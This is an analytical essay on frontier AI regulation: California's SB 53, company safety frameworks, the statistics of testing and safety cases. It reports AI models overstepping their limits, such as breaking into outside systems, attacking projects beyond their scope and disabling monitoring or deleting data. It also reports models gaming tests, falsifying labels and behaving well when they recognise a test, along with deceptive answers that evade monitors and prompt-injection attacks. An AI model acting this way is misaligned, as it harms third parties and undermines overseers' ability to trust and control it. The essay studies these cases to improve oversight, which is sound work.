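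Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher writes that this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stayed in a voluntary policy. If Gallagher is right, the state can enforce only the less detailed framework. Anthropic may have wanted a legal text that it didn't have to amend every time its research changed.

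One company's caution may also depend on how careful its rivals are. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without them. Google DeepMind's framework also lets it consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors. Such clauses are reasonable for a single company, since its safeguards do little good when an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

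Comparable reports would let different readers rank companies in roughly the same order. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The two projects partly measure different things, because AI Lab Watch covers more than the companies' frameworks. But companies also define their terms differently. xAI's framework sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

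OpenAI has since written a second definition for legal purposes, which includes harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company took these figures, with little change, from SB 53.

### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 for the first time. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

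OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. So OpenAI had to interpret an unclear sentence and estimate an ability it couldn't measure well, and it decided both questions in favour of release.

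In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three tiers of danger for each except manipulation. For instance, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations.

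On September 14 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports on a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, and two of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

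The *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser than the news reports suggest. OpenAI undertook to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", whereas Nolan and Forlini write that it promised to give every new model a tier in all four categories. The company described its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It also promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but that passage doesn't mention tiers. OpenAI could therefore argue that it assigned tiers privately, or that assigning them was not yet practicable for some risks.

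The complaint about loss of control is stronger than the one about manipulation. If OpenAI assessed that risk for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with the results. If it did not assess the risk, it seems not to have followed its own framework, which says that before accepting a risk "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI might answer that other tests in its published reports amount to such an assessment. A court would have to settle that, but it could do so by comparing two documents, without deciding whether Astra was safe.

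The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had written something specific. If the framework had only promised to "consider loss of control as appropriate", the group would have had nothing to compare with the reports on the new models. Tyler Johnston, its founder, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A lawyer advising a developer could reasonably conclude that every tier, number and deadline in a framework adds legal risk and that vague wording adds almost none.

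OpenAI probably wrote tiers because of Europe's Code of Practice, which requires measurable ones. OpenAI's four categories are the same as the Code's, and SB 53 requires only that a company describe how it sets thresholds. California may therefore be able to enforce a commitment that a European rule led the company to write. If so, lawmakers can counter the incentive to be vague by requiring a minimum of specific content, even if each company chooses its own figures.

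Even with published tiers, the framework would leave OpenAI a lot of freedom, because it does not list the safeguards each tier requires or name a tier at which the company must not release a model. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but does not specify those levels.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against OpenAI, but apparently over other matters. In late September he served a subpoena as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he filed a public-nuisance suit, also about cybersecurity incidents, that accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department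 of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Neither action shows that the state accepts the Midas Project's reading of the framework.

### The case for leaving the standard open

SB 53 requires companies to keep their commitments but sets no minimum for those commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants federal agencies to set standards, points out that a developer could comply by writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

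Defenders of the law can point out that it punishes false statements, so a company can't claim to be careful while doing nothing. This constrains companies that want to reassure customers and investors, but it gives them another reason to say little, since making fewer claims lowers their risk of making a false one.

Publicity may discourage a company from admitting that it does nothing. The transparency index provides some evidence for this. Between 2023 and 2024, after researchers published the first scores and asked companies for reports, the average rose from 37 to 58, and every company scored in both years disclosed something new. The low average in 2025 suggests that the pressure does not last by itself. It also works only if readers can tell good reports from bad ones, which is difficult when each company uses its own categories.

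The best argument for deliberately vague standards is that an exact pass mark can backfire. Companies may train a model to pass the test without making it safer, or stop improving it once it barely passes. Karnofsky's account suggests that a threshold with severe consequences also puts pressure on the people who judge whether a model has crossed it. An exact threshold may also go out of date within months. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Singer and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies.

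These are good reasons not to write a permanent pass mark into a statute, but they don't justify letting a company decide what to record. A law could leave the acceptable level of cyber risk open and still require every developer to publish its threshold, the test it used, the result and any change since the last version. These disclosures would also provide better evidence for the later rules Singer and colleagues have in mind.

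Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but thinks the companies shouldn't either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. OpenAI has written that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and has called for democratically accountable standards and independent verification.

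### Vagueness compared with other causes

Precise wording should largely stop any behaviour that vague wording causes, but several of the behaviours above would probably continue. A company that won't disclose how much computing power it used in training knows the figure, and nobody disputes what "computing power" means. Zhu's finding that companies announce strengthenings more readily than weakenings also has little to do with how anyone defines safety.

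Competitive pressure led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Gallagher reports that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A more precise promise might have been harder to keep, because it would have left less room for interpretation. Competition would matter less if every developer had the same duty.

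If OpenAI was required to provide the missing risk tiers, weak enforcement is a likely reason it didn't. ARI notes that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Gallagher compares the maximum fine of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The state does seem to be adding staff expertise. In February Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its knowledge of AI through a new oversight programme (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

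Vague language mattered in the arguments over GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's "material increase". In both cases the company had written the unclear words itself, and the law let it interpret them. A regulator with the power to reject an unclear framework could have asked for clearer wording before the release.

Immature science probably explains much of the failure to define risk tolerances. Scores compiled by Stelling and colleagues roughly separate what companies could already do from what nobody yet knows how to do. On governance, which includes audits and risk committees, a company that combined the best existing provisions would score 75 percent, but the median score is 20 percent. Most companies could therefore improve by copying practices that a competitor has already adopted. On risk analysis, even a company that combined the best provisions would score only 39 percent.

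A similar gap appears among the safeguards. The highest score for any framework was 74 percent on protecting model weights from theft, but only 40 percent on preventing misuse. Companies can use established cybersecurity standards to protect their weights. Amazon's framework, for example, names the encryption standards it uses. No equally mature standard exists for preventing misuse. A clearer law would not supply the missing methods. If a legislature ordered developers to state the yearly probability that their models will cause a catastrophe, they would give precise figures, but neither they nor the regulator could show that the figures were right.

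## What a measurable safety criterion requires

A safety criterion has to be checkable, so a yearly probability of catastrophe that nobody can check doesn't qualify, however precise it is. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The document recommended that companies tie thresholds to testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one. It also warned that the science of evaluation was too young for such observations to catch every known risk reliably.

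### From a word to a test

Turning the word "safe" into a threshold of that kind takes seven decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's risks, describes tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests provide an example of each decision.

1. Name the harm and who could suffer it. Here it is severe harm to the public from a known biological threat.
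2. Describe how the harm would come about. OpenAI assumes a novice whose main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how that people pick up by doing the work.
3. Choose an indicator, meaning something a tester can observe. One of OpenAI's indicators is the score on 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about such know-how.
4. Set a threshold. OpenAI uses 80 percent, which is the score that results from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.
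5. Fix the procedure, including the version of the model, its safeguards and tools, the number of attempts, and who marks the answers.
6. State the uncertainty. Astra's unadjusted score was 63.33 percent, or 38 out of 60. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.
7. Say in advance what result counts as failure and what happens then. A score above 80 percent is one reason to rate a model "High", and that rating requires stronger safeguards.

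In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria while planning, before it analyses any risk (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A developer that sets its threshold after seeing its model's test scores can put it just above them.

A measurable safety criterion must specify the test procedure, because changing the procedure can reverse the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes tests of one underlying model with several sets of safeguards. With full production safeguards, the model refused every request for help in evading biological screening. An early version without the separate programs that watch for dangerous biology rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time, even with those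 programs switched off. Within a few weeks, the claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests" was therefore true of some versions and false of another.

### Validity and reliability

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It is reliable if different assessors, or the same assessor on different days, get the same result. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but not valid. When the British government asks for agreement among observers, it is mainly asking for reliability. Observers could all agree that a model scored 79 percent on a biology exam and still be wrong about whether it would help a terrorist.

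*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applied these two ideas to Anthropic's first safety framework. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic inferred it from test scores and red-teaming. Kasirzadeh objected that a red team is limited by its members' skill and imagination. Anthropic also hadn't justified defining a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Kasirzadeh warned that a company could argue for a higher figure to escape scrutiny. Anthropic has since replaced that framework, and California has set thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in law. Companies can no longer choose the threshold, but setting it by law doesn't explain why it should be 50 people.

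OpenAI's card describes several recent tests of doubtful validity. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in using a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI concluded that memory may have inflated the score and built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. OpenAI also retired a test of protein design. Testers had not told the models how many of the five candidates in each task were correct, but some preliminary versions of the model worked it out from a computer setting whose name included "single_true".

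Safety test results can also be unreliable, as in Levy and Perl's example of models that switch between refusing and obeying after trivial changes in formatting. Comparisons between models can be even less reliable. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 research by Chouldechova and colleagues on attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a model to misbehave. That research found that differences in these rates often reflect how researchers measured them more than how good the attacks were. The paper also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who found that models can give deceptive answers that fool every monitor they tested that looks only at a model's output.

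Two tests of Astra gave very different results for what sounds like the same property. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a new evaluation of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a different test, reported in OpenAI's system card, which simulated difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the institute changed the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. A law that required models to "stay within their authorised scope" would have to specify which test it meant, including the wording of the instructions.

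Some apparent improvements in safety may just be improvements in general ability, and critics call it "safetywashing" when a company presents gains in ability as gains in safety. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, accepts that Astra handles sensitive requests better than its predecessor. But it argues that models handle such requests well mainly because they are smart enough to work out the right response. If that is correct, scores on these requests would probably rise with each more intelligent model, whether or not the developer had done any safety work. An assessor could check for this by comparing models of similar general ability. If their safety scores hardly differ, the safety test adds little to a test of general ability.

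### Why developers use capability thresholds

Most frontier developers set thresholds for what a model can do and leave the probability of harm unstated. An invented calculation shows why. Suppose that each year:

- 100 people try to make a biological weapon with a model's help
- one in ten of them gets past the safeguards
- for each person who does, the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000

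The model then adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.0009 = 0.009 expected attacks a year, or roughly one every 110 years. A government could compare that figure and the number of deaths per attack to a risk threshold.

Testing a model's abilities helps estimate only how much it raises an attacker's chance of success. Red-teaming helps estimate how many people get past the safeguards. No test of the model can show how many people will attempt an attack, and if the true number is 1,000 instead of 100, the risk is ten times higher. A capability threshold avoids the question of how many will try. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, calls such thresholds a "compelling compromise" in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It also recommends thresholds based on outcomes, for which testers measure how far access to a model would let an attacker carry out a scenario specified in advance. That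 is closer to measuring risk but still leaves out the number of attackers.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing companies' loose and differing thresholds with a shared list of skills to test for. Standards bodies would break each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that the ability requires. If a model lacks one of these skills, it can't have the dangerous ability, and if a model gains several, its developer gets an early warning.

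This would make thresholds more reliable and comparable. Its validity depends on the list being right, because a model might reach the dangerous ability by a route the experts didn't foresee. In 2023, the British government suggested a simpler precaution of adding a lower "buffer" threshold, so that a company has to act before its model reaches the level of real concern.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

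Some safety claims are about how often a model misbehaves, and a regulator can use standard statistics for these. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests. A tester sends the model n requests, chosen at random from the kind it will receive in use, and gets no dangerous answers.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The tester wants to find the highest p that would still give a perfect run at least a 5 percent chance, which is the usual cut-off. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is close to 3/n when n is large. This is the 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

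| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The developer therefore needs about 300,000 trials with no dangerous answers to support its claim, and even then a popular service could produce 1,000 such answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what "dangerous" covers, because a thousand rude replies would do far less harm than a thousand sets of working instructions for a weapon.

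The rules also have to cover what happens if the tester sees a failure. With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need roughly 474,000 trials to support the same claim. A developer that fixes the bad answer and reruns the same questions has shown only that the model now passes those questions.

Having people read 300,000 answers is expensive, so developers often use another AI model to grade them, and that model makes mistakes. If it misses one dangerous answer in five, the true upper bound is 25 percent higher than the formula gives. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people have to check 300 false alarms.

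In one real case, OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave as a coding assistant inside the company. It ran 54,218 tasks and had a monitor rate any misconduct from 0 to 4, where 4 means the conduct was part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's intentions. The monitor gave no task a 4, so by the formula, the true rate of 4s on similar tasks is probably below 1 in 18,000, provided the monitor catches every case. It gave 34 tasks a 3, for conduct such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

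### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but attackers look for requests that nobody tested, and they can keep trying. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts to hijack it with malicious instructions hidden in outside content such as web pages. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each failure.

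For another set of attacks, OpenAI reports the worst case, counting the model as successful only if it resists all n attempts in a given budget. A regulator could use the same form of criterion, for example "no success within 1,000 attempts by this attacking program". This resembles the nuclear regulator's practice of specifying the attackers a plant must repel. Such a criterion works only while the specified attacker is about as good as real ones. The LessWrong commentary concludes from OpenAI's results that a determined person will get past Astra's own refusals, though the company's outside monitoring may still catch them.

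The trials must also be independent. Suppose a tester reaches 300,000 trials by asking 300 questions 1,000 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the question, the repetitions add little and the tester has something closer to 300 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra 20,000 times on a simulated research task whose instructions explained how false data labels would cause harm, and found no false labels. The formula would put the failure rate below about 1 in 6,700, but only for the task with that explanation. When Apollo left the explanation out, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs.

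A model's ability to recognise tests is harder to correct for. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, no number of clean trials shows how it will behave in real use. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI discarded the runs in which the model mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol in the remaining runs. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra had become less likely to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning.

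The LessWrong commentary makes a stronger argument, that OpenAI's 0 percent result for exceeding permitted targets suggests Astra has learned when not to try. The writer would have welcomed a fall of 50 to 75 percent, but the rate fell suddenly to zero in a situation where a misbehaving model would almost certainly get caught. One reader objected that the writer would have found any number alarming. The objection has some force, because a safety criterion has to be one that some result could satisfy. But an assessor can investigate the writer's interpretation by checking whether Astra behaves worse in tests that are harder to recognise, which would support it. Recognising a test could also make a model look less safe than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute noted that Astra often suspected that its environment was simulated. If Astra attacked outside projects only because it correctly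 judged them to be fake, those attacks are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

The calculation is least useful where a single failure could be catastrophic. A service with 100 million requests a day handles 36.5 billion a year. To show that it will produce fewer than 0.01 catastrophic answers a year on average, a tester would need about 11 trillion trials without one such answer, equal to 300 years of traffic. Testers could greatly reduce that number by counting only requests from people who intend mass murder, but they would then need a representative sample of such requests, which nobody has.

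### The certification method in *Bounding the Black Box*

Levy and Perl propose a way to support claims of very low failure rates with fewer trials. First, a public authority chooses the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. They insist that engineers can't derive these choices and that developers shouldn't make them, because the acceptable failure rate is a judgement about what society will tolerate. Then a tester checks the system with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't require access to the system's inner workings.

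Levy and Perl's example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. RoMA starts with one image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with added glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each copy, it records the confidence score of the wrong answer that the system rates most likely. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test.

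Suppose the wrong answer gets an average confidence of 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and wins at 50 percent. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, which a normally distributed score would reach about once in 3.5 million cases. A few thousand samples could therefore support a claim that would require about ten million failure-free trials under the simpler formula. gRoMA repeats the process for many images of pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system gets its certificate only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

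The saving comes from assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. A statistical check on a few thousand scores can confirm that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but it provides little evidence about the events that matter, which happen once in millions of cases. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system. They also limit the certificate to random disturbances, so it doesn't cover attackers, and it lapses if the system or its surroundings change materially.

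The margin for sampling error is another difficulty. For the braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula they describe as very conservative. For 99 percent confidence and a margin no larger than one in a billion, the standard form of the inequality requires more than two billion billion images. The braking case is a proof of concept, and they list certifying a real deployed system as future work.

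The method is poorly suited to language models. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl accept that the method can't give a formal guarantee in such cases. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of results from exhaustive counting. But the models in that comparison gave stable answers about 94 percent of the time. An error of 0.17 points hardly matters at that rate, but it would be 170 times a limit of 1 in 100,000.

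A tester can narrow the range of inputs until the scores look normally distributed, for example by replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate then covers less of what users type. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. A reporting law could still use the method's first stage, which doesn't depend on the bell curve.

### What a test report should contain

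Even without an agreed pass mark, a regulator can require developers to describe their tests fully enough for someone else to judge them. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose such a standard for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They distinguish descriptive statements, such as "the model refused 94 percent of these prompts", from claims that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. For each claim of the second kind, authors would have to provide:

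- the evidence needed to check it, including the prompts, the marking rules and the exact version of the model
- the testing environment, such as an offline laboratory or the live service
- which parts of the surrounding system were present, such as monitoring or referral to a human
- the sources of uncertainty, including errors by an AI marker and the possibility that the model recognised the test
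- a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty for every numerical claim
- a level of disclosure, with reasons for any secrecy

By default, authors would publish the evidence. If publication would help attackers, they could show it to a confidential panel instead. If they can't show it to the panel either, they may still mention the result but may not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold or is fit for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling the claim".

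Their invented example is a paper reporting that a model stays below a threshold for weapons assistance on 2,400 prompts. The accompanying statement discloses that the testers used only single questions, gave the model no tools, and didn't estimate how often the AI marker was wrong. The threshold may still be the right one, but a reader can now see that the result is weak evidence of what a patient user with better software could get from the model.

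These rules would apply only to conference papers, and companies usually announce their safety results elsewhere. But a reporting law could require the same items from every developer, and an official could reject a report that left any out. The rules would mostly improve reliability, by letting other people repeat the test. Repeating an invalid test gives the same wrong answer, but people who can see the questions are more likely to notice that the test measures the wrong thing.

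### Value judgements in the scoring

OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes, which Martino Lena identified as a value judgement, affected the model's test scores. On the 60 questions about laboratory know-how, the company had at least three ways to score a refusal:

| Treatment of refusals | Score | Compared with the 80 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong answers | 63 percent (38 of 60) | Below |
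| Leave them out | About 86 percent (38 of 44) | Above |
| Count them as correct answers | 90 percent (54 of 60) | Above |

OpenAI reports the first and third scores and relies on the third as a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. SecureBio excludes refusals in its own tests of Astra, a method that would give the 86 percent here. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make sense for measuring how much help an ordinary user gets, but it would be misleading if somebody later found a way around the refusals.

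The choice of how to score refusals changed the result on only one of OpenAI's four tests at this level. Under either method, Astra was above the threshold on two others and below it on the fourth. OpenAI would probably have rated the model "High" anyway. But the cautious method gives a model a higher score for dangerous knowledge when it refuses more questions. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores to its safety training. Anyone comparing the adjusted scores of successive models could mistake an increase in refusals for an increase in dangerous knowledge.

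Better methods can shrink this problem. For its tests of more advanced biological abilities, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had not trained to refuse, so there was much less to guess about. But testers make other value judgements that no technique removes. OpenAI sets several thresholds at the score of the 80th-percentile expert, when it could have chosen the average expert or the best. For three of its newer tests, it wrote that setting a threshold was "difficult" and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The 95 percent in the failure-rate formula is also a choice, about how often to tolerate a wrong conclusion. Every test requires choices like these, and a government can make them itself or leave them to the developer.

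### Which harms can have a criterion now

A regulator could set a workable criterion today for misconduct that an assessor can recognise from the model's output alone, such as producing sexual images of children or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The criterion would state the setting, the attacker's budget and the highest acceptable rate of misconduct. An assessor can also measure unfair ranking of job applicants by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's sex. Discrimination falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the state's frontier law omits at least one harm that is fairly easy to test.

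A good capability criterion is possible for hacking because a computer can check whether an attack worked, though the tests need constant replacement, as the ExploitBench result shows. Biological weapons capability is harder to test because nobody can ethically run the full experiment, so testers have to rely on exams, partial laboratory tasks and harmless stand-ins. A regulator could still adopt a provisional threshold and require stronger safeguards for models above it. In both cases, the criterion would show that a model had become capable enough to need safeguards, but not how likely an attack was.

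Loss of control doesn't have a comparable criterion yet. A regulator can set a limit on misbehaviour in a particular test, but as long as models recognise tests, a pass is weak evidence about their behaviour elsewhere. Testing one model before release also wouldn't reveal harms that build up through many models or long chains of events. Kasirzadeh gives the examples of several models that are harmless individually but dangerous together, and of disinformation that gradually destroys trust in institutions.

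A safety criterion can only cover dangers that someone has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a few predefined categories. A law that required only passing scores on known dangers would give developers little reason to look for others.

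## What would count as proof of safety

A demand for proof has three parts that people often confuse. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how sure the judge must be. The form of proof is the kind of support that counts, such as a test result, a mathematical proof or a written argument.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when little is known, as with frontier AI. If the regulator must produce the evidence, as under the EU's AI Act, a lack of knowledge favours the developer. Under a licensing law, it would count against the developer, much as it counts against employers under Britain's workplace safety law.

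A risk threshold is the amount of risk a law accepts, while the standard of proof is how sure someone must be that the real risk lies below it. The two are easily confused. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample threshold: a model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in 10 million a year. Suppose a developer argues that its model meets this limit, but the argument has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is one in 1,000 a year. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times the limit. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so a strict threshold gives little protection if the law accepts weak arguments.

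### Why nobody should expect a mathematical proof

A mathematical proof shows that a statement always follows from its assumptions. Engineers can prove some properties of software this way, such as that a program never reads memory it has no permission to read. To prove a model safe in open use, they would first have to express "this causes no serious harm" as an exact statement about the model's inputs and outputs. But whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing emails.

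This obstacle lies in stating the theorem, so a better mathematician or a more powerful proving program wouldn't remove it. A developer could replace "harm" with a list of forbidden outputs and try to prove that the model never produces one, but even a successful proof would cover only the outputs on that list.

Proof is more useful for parts of the system around a model. A developer might prove that the software enclosing a test environment never opens a connection to the internet, provided that staff have set it up as the proof assumes. That assumption can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.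 A proof that assumed the correct configuration would still have been valid, but it would not have prevented the incidents. Aviation and nuclear regulators don't ask for a mathematical proof that a whole aircraft or reactor is safe.

### Safety cases

Older industries often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics had concluded that companies following fixed design rules were not thinking hard enough about the safety of their own systems.

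A safety case consists of an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. Test results alone don't qualify, because they lack the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. A record showing that the developer followed good practice doesn't qualify either. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the argument has to overcome that assumption.

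Suppose a developer claims that for the next six months Model X, used through the company's own service, will give novices no material help towards a biological weapon. The developer defines "no material help" by a trial on harmless laboratory tasks, in which the success rate of novices with Model X must be at most 5 percentage points higher than that of novices with only a search engine. The claim depends on all five sub-claims in the developer's argument.

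| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover the steps at which novices usually fail | Review by independent biologists and security specialists | Experts can foresee the routes a novice with a model would take | Somebody finds a route that avoids those steps |
| With safeguards on, the model adds at most 5 points | The trial | The harmless tasks are good stand-ins, and volunteers try as hard as an attacker would | A larger trial, or one with better tools, finds a bigger gap |
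| Users cannot easily get round the safeguards | Red-teaming with a stated budget of time and money | Real attackers are no better than the red team | A working trick appears online |
| The safeguards cover everyone who uses the model | Logs, and spot checks of each way of reaching it | The list of ways is complete | One group's requests turn out to bypass the filters |
| The model and its setting stay the same | Version records and a security audit | The records are accurate, and nobody has copied the weights | Theft, an update or a new tool |

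The trial has to be large enough to support the claim. If about 10 percent of each group succeed, a trial with 100 people per group has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way on the difference between the groups, so it can't support a claim about a 5-point difference. The developer would need roughly 280 people in each group.

The example also shows that premise 1 is partly right, because proof does require a criterion. The developer needed a pass mark for "material help", though only for this claim, and someone might reasonably object that 5 points is too generous.

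Defeaters of this kind do occur. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes one that would have invalidated the fourth sub-claim. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model check what the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. The gap may have done no damage, but for eleven months any argument that relied on the filters covering everybody was wrong, however well the filters performed in tests.

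Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although practitioners mostly think they work. A neat table can also make a weak argument look rigorous. In the example, much of the conclusion depends on a briefly stated assumption that red-teamers are as good as real attackers.

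### Arguments from inability

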